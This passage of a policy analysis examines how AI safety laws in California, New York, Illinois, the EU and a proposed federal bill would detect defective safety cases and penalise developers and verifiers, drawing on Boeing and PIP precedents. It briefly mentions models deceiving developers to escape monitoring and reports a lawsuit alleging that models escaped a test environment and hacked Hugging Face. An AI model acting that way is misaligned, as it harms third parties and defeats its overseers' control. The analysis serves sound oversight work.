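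A compliance audit is also narrower, because it checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework never called for testing a version trained not to refuse, the auditor has no deviation to report and the 5% figure stands. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likens this kind of check to a professor glancing at an essay to see that it answers the question, without judging its arguments. The audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 appear to be of this kind, since the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes them as audits of compliance with the act's framework requirements.

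Employees are often the only people who know about an omission. The evaluator whose warning the project head overruled could tell an enforcer about a test left out of every report. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would cover the evaluator but perhaps not an engineer on another team. Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation, seek an injunction and recover their legal fees, while the Illinois and New York acts expressly create no private right to sue.

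In Illinois, that gap may be smaller than it looks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures, and employees can already sue under that older law. Illinois requires developers to set up internal reporting processes too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state's enhanced duties in this area among the features that set its law apart from those of California and New York. An internal channel is useful only if complaints go to someone other than the manager who left out the result.

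Whistleblowers can report only what they recognise as wrong. If the whole team believes refusals should count as failures, nobody will see anything to disclose. An employee may also mistake a technical disagreement for concealment, so the enforcer still needs the logs.

An accident can expose a defect that nobody had noticed. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Such incidents include some events short of disaster, such as loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Near misses are valuable evidence. When a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, the safety-case team had a warning almost two years before the fatal fire. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the Under Secretary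 would have to review only the developers' reports.

Investigators must then connect the incident to a particular claim, and for that they need the version of the safety case in force at the time. And most defects never lead to an accident. If each defective case carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, about 99 out of 100 will produce no catastrophe to investigate.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers rely on the same material. Suppose a verifier misses half of all defects and the regulator misses 60%. If they fail for unrelated reasons, a defect gets past both 30% of the time. If the regulator only reads the verifier's report, it will miss nearly everything the verifier missed, and the figure will stay close to 50%. A regulator with a small staff would do better to rerun a few tests itself than to read every report closely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could similarly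 order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

### The two errors of review

A reviewer can err by accepting a defective safety case, which exposes the public to a danger the case had supposedly ruled out, or by rejecting a sound one, which delays a model that was safe enough to release. A reviewer who becomes stricter without learning anything new will make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second.

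The expected cost of a review adds both errors to the price of the work:

Expected cost = P(defective) × P(missed) × expected harm + P(sound) × P(rejected) × cost of delay + cost of review

Here P(missed) is the share of defective cases that the reviewer accepts, and P(rejected) is the share of sound cases that the reviewer turns down.

In an invented example, one submission in ten is defective, and the reviewer misses 30% of those. Each missed defect carries a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm, or $100 million on average. The expected cost of missed defects is therefore 0.10 × 0.30 × $100 million, or $3 million per submission. The reviewer also rejects 5% of sound cases, and each wrongful rejection delays a release by 30 days at $20 million a day, or $600 million. The expected cost of wrongful rejections is 0.90 × 0.05 × $600 million, or $27 million per submission. The review itself costs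 $5 million.

If the possible harm is $1 trillion, the first term rises to $300 million and nothing else changes. One alternative in the table is a stricter reviewer who misses half as many defects but rejects twice as many sound cases. The other is no review at all.

| Expected cost per submission | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases accepted | $3 million | $300 million |
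| Sound cases rejected | $27 million | $27 million |
| Review | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $35 million | $332 million |
| Total with a stricter reviewer | $60.5 million | $209 million |
| Total with no review | $10 million | $1 billion |

If the estimated harm is $10 billion, wrongful delay is the largest cost, and someone who took the figures literally would abolish the review. At $1 trillion, the strict reviewer is the best choice. The reviewer is equally competent in both columns, so the change in the harm estimate is enough to reverse the policy. With these figures, the ordinary review pays for itself once the harm exceeds about $46 billion, and the stricter one becomes preferable at $180 billion.

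Nobody can measure the harm that accurately. Under SB 53, $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophe, while people who worry about engineered pandemics are thinking of losses in the trillions. The 1% is just as uncertain. A regulator should therefore work out the point at which its decision would change, then judge which side of that point the evidence supports. It shouldn't take the estimate from the developer, which bears the cost of delay directly but would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe.

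The formula also treats the share of defective submissions as fixed, but developers would probably take less care if nobody checked their work. If 35% of cases were defective without a review, the expected harm in the first column would be $35 million, the same as the total cost with a review. The delay figure may be too high, because some of the developer's lost revenue goes to its competitors and is not a loss to society.

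The same figures are a reason not to treat a rejection as proof of wrongdoing. Out of 1,000 submissions, this reviewer would reject 70 defective cases and 45 sound ones, so nearly four in ten of the rejected developers would have submitted a sound case. An enforcer that penalised every rejected developer would punish the 45 with sound cases and miss the 30 whose defective cases the reviewer accepted.

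### Who pays for a repeat review

A defective case usually needs a second review after the developer has redone the work. Under a flat fee, the regulator would pay for that review itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive avoids this by billing operators of offshore installations by the hour for assessing their safety cases. Under a separate scheme, it charges businesses for the time its inspectors spend dealing with a material breach of health and safety law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also bills licence applicants for the hours its staff spend on their applications.

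The US Food and Drug Administration charges a fee when a company applies for approval of a new drug. If the application is too incomplete to review, the agency can refuse to file it. The agency then refunds most of the fee, but the company normally owes the full fee again if it resubmits.

A retained fee penalises an application with obvious gaps, but not one that is complete and false. Hourly charging penalises more kinds of defect, because a confusing or unreliable submission takes longer to check. But it also charges honest developers more when their models are unusual, and gives the regulator little reason to work quickly.

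Neither charge would change a frontier developer's behaviour much. If delay costs the developer $20 million a day, a second $5 million review costs as much as six hours of delay. The better reason for charging is to pay for competent staff without asking taxpayers to fund the work of correcting a company's mistakes.

The American AI texts only partly adopt this principle. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would cover the cost of the registration scheme but not of reading safety reports. Developers would hire their own verifiers, so they would presumably pay for the extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order.

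California's AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, who will pay an annual fee that cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the responsible agency estimated this cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, enough to keep some small specialist firms out.

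### What outside reviewers must do

Under all the American schemes, developers choose and pay their outside reviewers, so the law has to give reviewers some reason to report problems. Only Illinois has enacted a requirement to hire an outside reviewer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The requirement will apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

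| Scheme | Must developers hire a reviewer? | What does the reviewer judge? | Does it protect the reviewer from lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Yes, if very large | Whether precautions are adequate | Yes, almost completely |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Yes, if large | Whether the developer followed its framework | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if large, from 2028 | Whether the developer complied with the framework requirements | Bars private suits under the act itself |
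| California's SB 813 | No | Risks of an AI system or model | No |
| California's AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No |

The FRONTIER Act demands the most of its verifiers. The lead assessor would have to sign a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence on any of several grounds, including failing to follow its approved methods, losing its independence or using methods that technology has made obsolete.

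A verifier also loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. The bill makes no allowance for honest error, so a verifier that missed a hidden ability would lose its business even if it had searched as thoroughly as anyone could. This would give verifiers a strong reason to list every conceivable weakness in their reports, which would protect their licences but make the serious warnings harder to find.

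The bill is oddly lenient towards a verifier that lies. Section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentation, but its civil fines apply only to developers. The verifier would lose its licence and might face prosecution under the general law against lying to a federal agency.

California signed SB 813 and AB 1405 into law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the scheme voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January, though the state has until 2028 to write the rules. The rules must include procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, taking into account misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence.

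Under SB 813, when an AI system harms someone and the case goes to court, an audit under a recognised standard is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the jury that it hired a verifier, but the jury can still find that it was careless. This avoids giving developers an incentive to buy protection from lawsuits by finding an agreeable verifier.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the developer during the previous 12 months. They also may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the state, so the state could learn of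 a defect that an audit firm's staff found and the firm ignored.

An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted text forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer afterward therefore has a reason to review it leniently.

An auditor's signature certifies less in California than it would under the FRONTIER Act. The Californian auditor certifies that the audit followed the state act's requirements, not that the report is accurate. An auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration, and the state may refer it to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. This is a sensible way to handle a missing form, but a strange way to handle a false report.

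Neither Californian law addresses whether an injured person can sue the reviewer, so ordinary law applies. Illinois bars private suits under its act, but probably not ordinary negligence claims. American courts have been reluctant to let third parties sue financial auditors for carelessness, but more willing to allow claims when a careless inspection leads to physical injury. Either line of cases could apply to an AI auditor, depending on the harm.

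### The PIP implants and the KPMG inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. European law required an outside body to certify PIP's quality system, and the company hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved files, and hid this from TÜV's auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

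A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

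TÜV had certified a system for making implants, much as an AI compliance auditor certifies that a developer follows its framework. Both can find the paperwork in order while the product differs from its description. Both can address this by arriving unannounced and comparing the documents with records that the company produced for some other purpose. An AI auditor could check the reported number of test runs against computing bills. The product itself is harder to check in AI, because a laboratory can identify the wrong silicone, but no equivalent test will reveal every dangerous ability in a model.

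In the KPMG case, auditors misled the regulator that checks their work. Britain's Financial Reporting Council inspects a sample of company audits each year. KPMG staff gave its inspectors false or misleading documents about two audits, one of the outsourcing company Regenersis and the other of Carillion, a construction and services group that collapsed in January 2018. Staff had created some of the documents later, for the inspection, but presented them as records of work done during the audit. KPMG discovered the problem and reported it, and a disciplinary tribunal fined the firm in 2022.

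The case was about misleading the inspectors, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether the companies' accounts were wrong. This precedent is useful for AI because an enforcer may be able to prove that a verifier backdated its records even when it cannot prove that the verifier misjudged a model. To make such proof possible, the law should require verifiers to keep time-stamped working papers that nobody can alter without detection. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to keep supporting materials for five years but lets regulators decide what form those materials take.

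### Whether verifiers should be immune from suit

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. People who suffered only financial or property losses could not sue the verifier. Victims of death or serious physical injury could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's internal documents until a court had resolved any early motion to dismiss.

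The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification and despite an obvious and very high risk. A verifier that signed its report without opening the results file would be grossly careless, but it would probably have had no wrongful purpose and so would be immune.

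The case for giving verifiers immunity from lawsuits is that nobody competent would review safety cases without it. A verifier that earns $5 million for a review can't pay for $10 billion in damage, and insurers may refuse to cover a risk they can't price. Fear of lawsuits could also lead verifiers to reject sound cases. Victims could still sue the developer, which built the model and has far more money. To keep verifiers accountable, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, relies on the government's power to revoke their licences. King argues that competition and reputation would also keep them accountable, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier.

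Competition among verifiers is the weak part of this argument. Developers choose their verifier and benefit from one that is quick and cheap, while the public benefits from one that is hard to satisfy. Revocation is a serious threat, but it may come only after a catastrophe, and Commerce would hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers had one. To address the risk of having too few verifiers, the bill requires yearly reports on their number and capacity. Lawsuits would give verifiers another reason to be careful, and would uncover internal documents that a regulator might never request.

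The invented figures suggest that liability would help less than its supporters hope. Suppose a verifier could save $4 million by doing almost no work, but would then miss every defect instead of 30% of them. If it had to pay in full for a $10 billion catastrophe, its expected liability per review would rise from $3 million to $10 million, and that $7 million increase would exceed the savings. But no verifier could pay $10 billion. If it went bankrupt after paying $50 million, its expected liability would rise from $15,000 to $50,000, an increase of only $35,000 against savings of $4 million.

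Some protection against ruinous claims is therefore reasonable, and it weakens deterrence only slightly. Capping claims for gross carelessness would be better than barring them, because victims could then recover something and obtain the documents. The bill's larger gap is that it sets no fine for a verifier that does careless work, even if a catastrophe follows. Congress could close this gap by letting Commerce order a second team to repeat a random sample of reviews, and by letting it fine any verifier that had plainly not done the work, whether or not the model had hurt anyone.

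## Setting a penalty on the company

Once an enforcer has found a defect and worked out who was at fault, it has to decide how much the developer should pay. In California, a developer pays at most $1 million for one false statement about catastrophic risk, while the European Commission could fine a company with $70 billion in annual sales up to $2.1 billion for misleading it. Both are company penalties, which fall on the developer as a legal entity.

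### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
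| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (other AI rules) | From 1% of turnover or €7.5 million up to 7% or €35 million, depending on the breach | Mainly national authorities | In force, though some of the duties behind it start later |
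| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Not enacted |

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four grounds on which California can fine a large developer: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and violating its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) repeats the four grounds almost word for word and adds a higher maximum for later violations. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version the Senate passed, adds a fifth ground, failing to have an independent audit.

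Both California and New York started with higher figures. California legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) contains what appears to be an earlier text of the RAISE Act, also with a $10 million cap. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", though he called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

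Penalties for registration failures are smaller. Under the same Illinois text, the state's emergency management agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, which gives the developer's owners and contact details, or for failing to correct false information in it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for similar failures would be $10,000 a day.

In Europe, Article 101 matters most to a frontier developer. It covers breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, and refusals to give the Commission access to a model. Article 99 covers AI systems, such as a hiring tool built on a model, and its highest fines are for practices that the Act bans. Its maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is 1% of turnover, or €7.5 million if that is higher. The maximum percentage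 for misleading a national authority about a hiring tool is therefore a third of the maximum for misleading the Commission about the underlying model.

### How many violations

The American caps apply per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes the altered score of 13% instead of the true 31%. It makes the claim about two versions of its model in a transparency report, a blog post and a press release, all of which stay online for 200 days. A court could count one violation for the altered score, two for the model versions, three for the documents or 200 for the days.

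| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each statement | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 200 | $200 million | $598 million |

The last column assumes that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", even if the state proves them all in one lawsuit. A developer would argue that the higher fine is for companies that ignored a warning, so a violation is subsequent only if it follows an earlier judgment.

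Counting each day of a breach as a separate violation is hard to defend in California. A neighbouring chapter of the same code, on disclosing AI-generated content, makes each day a "discrete violation", as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* shows. SB 53's penalty section has no such sentence, so a court would probably infer that legislators chose not to impose a daily fine. Oddly, a year-long breach of the neighbouring chapter, at $5,000 a day, could then lead to fines of about $1.8 million, more than California could collect for a single violation concerning catastrophic risk.

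Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, each day a violation continues is a separate violation, so one false statement left up for 200 days could cost a developer $200 million, and three could cost $600 million. The developer could still argue that it makes a false statement only once, on the day of publication, and that only an omission continues. That argument is weaker for a transparency report, which the developer must keep available to the public, than for a press release.

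A penalty based on a very high count of violations might be overturned on appeal, because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. A judge who can set the amount by severity may choose a low figure for each violation to avoid a dispute over the total. Legislators could avoid much of this litigation by defining in the statute what counts as one violation.

### When a fine deters

A developer that considers cutting a corner compares the gain with the penalty it can expect. Let g be the gain, F the fine and p the detection probability, the chance that an enforcer will find the defect and prove it. On average the developer pays p × F, so the fine deters a company that looks only at the money if

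p × F > g, which means F > g / p.

The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning standard in 1968. In the invented example, the extra test that the evaluator asked for would have delayed the release by five days, at a cost of $20 million a day, so skipping it saves the developer $100 million. If the chance of detection and proof is 10%, the fine has to exceed $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion, to deter this.

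The next table applies the condition to the maximum fines, based on three statements for New York and Illinois and 200 days for the federal bill. It shows the European cap for companies of two sizes.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Average cost if p is 10% | Value of p needed to outweigh $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible |
| New York or Illinois, three violations | $7 million | $700,000 | Impossible |
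| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 200 days | $200 million | $20 million | 50% |
| EU, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | About 17% |
| EU, turnover of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | $210 million | About 5% |

A $1 million fine, the maximum in California, would not outweigh a $100 million gain even if detection were certain. With a 10% chance of detection, it still outweighs any gain below $100,000, which is enough to make a company publish a framework on time or keep an outdated page off its website. It is too low to make a company carry out the expensive parts of a safety case, such as running a month of tests or delaying a launch.

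A daily fine also has to exceed what the developer gains each day by leaving its report uncorrected. Once the developer in the example realises that its published score is false, correcting the report may mean withdrawing the model and losing $20 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day gives it little reason to make the correction. The FRONTIER Act's daily count therefore works best for omissions that are cheap to fix.

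Better detection can replace a larger fine. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of defects and the enforcer can prove fault in half of those cases. Then p is 35%, and the necessary fine falls from $1 billion to about $286 million. The value of p also depends on the enforcer's willingness to sue. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue, so a developer that expects the office not to sue can treat p as close to zero. The FRONTIER Act would let participating state attorneys general sue as well as the federal one, though a federal lawsuit would block or pause state claims over the same violations.

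The condition leaves out other motives. Executives may fear publicity more than the fine, and some would never file a false report, however large the gain. Neither the enforcer nor the developer knows p. An enforcer usually has to estimate g from launch schedules and sales forecasts, which it may obtain only after suing. The $1 billion figure is best treated as a rough guide to scale. A legislature that caps the fine at $1 million is relying on something other than the fine to stop the most profitable violations.

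### Caps and revenue

Legislators could also scale the fine to the size of the company. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day. A $1 million fine would then equal less than eight minutes' revenue, New York's $3 million about 23 minutes', and a European fine of 3% of annual revenue about 11 days'.

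Comparing a fine with a company's revenue can be misleading, because deterrence depends on the gain from the violation. A small fine can stop a rich company from doing something that would earn it very little. Revenue is still a useful guide, because the value of an earlier launch tends to grow with sales and a developer's revenue is much easier to establish than its gain from skipping a particular test. If the fine is a percentage of revenue, legislators also don't need to revise the amount as the industry grows.

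The European formula is weak because it bases the cap on turnover in the previous financial year. Suppose a developer's turnover was $20 billion last year and is $70 billion this year. The cap is $600 million, about 0.9% of this year's turnover, while the gain from releasing a model early reflects this year's sales. The lag could be worse if the Commission had to use the year before the violation. European competition law uses the year before the decision. If judges read Article 101 of the AI Act in the same way, the cap would rise during a long investigation of a growing company, but it would fall if the company's sales collapsed.

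A developer with no products is harder to penalize. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars to train a model but has sold nothing faces the European minimum cap of €15 million. In California it may face no civil penalty, because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold for SB 53's fines. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies that threshold to the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $400 million to $5 billion in one year would not be subject to the fines until the following January.

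Spending would be a better measure of a company in this position. The FRONTIER Act partly relies on it, since a developer counts as large only if it earns more than $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. But the bill uses these thresholds to assign duties, and keeps the fine at $1 million a day for everyone. A cap set at a percentage of turnover or AI spending, whichever was higher, would cover both the fast-growing company and the one with no sales.

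### Whether fining the company makes sense

The main reason to penalise the company is that it controls the review. Management decides how many people check a safety case, how long they get and whether an objection can delay a launch. In the earlier example, a manager gave the reviewers one afternoon instead of two weeks. A fine comes out of the same budget that would have paid for the missing days, so it gives management a reason to allow enough time. The enforcer also doesn't have to establish which employee changed 31% to 13%, which may be impossible if several people had access to the file. A fine of anything like $1 billion is also more than any individual employee could pay.

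One objection is that shareholders pay for something they didn't do. But they would have shared in the $100 million gain, and large investors in a private AI company can often ask how it reviews its models. The objection is stronger for employees who hold shares but had no say in the decision. The company may also recover the money by cutting jobs or safety research. A settlement can limit this by requiring the company to spend a set amount on compliance, although the company might count money it had already planned to spend.

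People can also come to treat a fine as a price. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and now felt they were paying for a service. A frontier developer's lawyers could likewise treat a $1 million fine as the cost of launching on schedule.

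The day-care study, in which more parents came late after a small fine was introduced, is a limited guide to companies, since guilt may not have restrained them much in the first place. It is evidence against small fines more than against fines in general, because a parent facing a ruinous charge would have arrived on time. Higher fines for repeat violations help, because a company that pays the first fine and carries on then faces a larger one. It also helps to pair the penalty with a public finding of wrongdoing and a court order to correct the document. The FRONTIER Act provides for such orders, but SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention them.

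Another objection is that no fine approaches the harm a defective safety case could allow. SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophe is a thousand times its maximum fine for one violation. But the fine punishes the defective document, and the state can collect it even if nobody has been hurt. Victims can sue for their losses under ordinary law, which the Illinois text expressly leaves in place. However, a developer, like a verifier, can't pay more than it owns, so neither the fine nor the lawsuits can make it take the whole risk into account, which is a reason to prevent the release in the first place.

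Large fines may also encourage concealment. Suppose a developer discovers, after filing, that its report is wrong. If it stays silent, it expects to pay p × F, the chance of detection times the full fine. If it confesses, it pays a fraction d of the fine for certain. Confessing is cheaper only if d is smaller than p. With a 10% chance of detection, the enforcer would have to cut the fine by more than 90%, a much deeper discount than regulators usually offer. The enforcer could instead raise the fine for staying silent, since the developer now knows its report is wrong and is deceiving the regulator deliberately.

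### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case is the fullest test of how a company penalty works when a manufacturer misleads a safety regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it.

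The deception concerned pilot training. A group within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots would need to move from older 737s to the MAX. Boeing wanted a short computer course, because expensive simulator sessions would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing had described MCAS to the FAA group as software that activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing's engineers later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off.

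Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and did not tell the FAA group. One, Mark Forkner, wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The group's final report, in July 2017, left out MCAS, and so did the manuals and training that airlines gave their pilots. The design change had made the document outdated, much as the June update did to the AI developer's report, and the people who knew did not correct it.

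In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, in three parts:

| Part of the 2021 settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion |
| Fund for the victims' families | $500 million |

The criminal fine was less than a tenth of the total. Most of the money went to airlines, which had strong commercial claims against Boeing anyway. The department set the fine at $243.6 million, its estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. In the deterrence condition, this means F was equal to g, and such a fine deters only a company that is certain of being caught. Federal law would have allowed a fine of twice the gain, but even that would deter only if the chance of detection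 and proof were above 50%. Boeing's chance of being caught without a crash was probably far lower.

The fine on Boeing was the only criminal penalty for the deception. Prosecutors also charged Forkner, but a Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts of wire fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. Boeing had already admitted that he deceived the regulator, but the admission and the verdict are legally compatible, since a company can settle for its own reasons and a jury has to be sure of an individual's guilt to convict.

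The settlement also required Boeing to improve its compliance programme. On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year period ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. In May the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but in December a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because of how the parties would choose an independent monitor.

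In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed not to prosecute Boeing, even though the company had broken its first agreement. Boeing accepted a fine of $487.2 million, the maximum, which was twice the gain, with credit for the half it had already paid. It also agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, despite his misgivings and the objections of many families, so Boeing was not convicted.

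The fine was small compared with Boeing's other losses. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. The 2021 fine was a little over 1% of that, and less than Boeing's average daily revenue in 2018. In 2022 Boeing paid the US Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million for misleading investors about the aircraft's safety, nearly as much as it had first paid for misleading the FAA.

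The market can't be relied on to punish bad safety work, so fines still matter. Boeing suffered losses larger than its fine only because two aircraft crashed and investigators could trace both crashes to MCAS. If the sensors had not failed, Boeing would have kept its savings. An AI developer would also keep its savings if its false safety case didn't lead to a disaster, and it might keep them if investigators couldn't connect a disaster to its model. A fine is one of the few sanctions that can apply whether or not a disaster follows, but, unlike Boeing's, it has to be large enough before anyone is hurt.

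### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. New York and Illinois cannot impose fines under their own laws until those laws take effect.

The closest thing to a test of SB 53 is the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the autonomy on which its defence depended and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous. If the state sued and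 won, it might establish only one violation, the release of one model without one set of safeguards. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million, unless a court counted a separate violation for each safeguard or each day.

California's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer over the safety of its model testing relies on laws that predate SB 53. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts of the suit do not mention penalties under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could in principle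 use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

SB 53 is a poor fit for the incident because it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in apparently hurt nobody. The state's allegations of deception are closer to a claim that a safety document was defective. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test the models. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out his company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

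The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), far less than SB 53's $1 million. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents, and if each counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, about 90 seconds of OpenAI's reported revenue. But Californian courts can count many more violations under this law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted more than 200,000 violations, based on how often the company had circulated misleading material. If a court counted each time a Californian read a misleading claim about OpenAI's testing, 400,000 readings at $2,500 each would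 bring the total to $1 billion.

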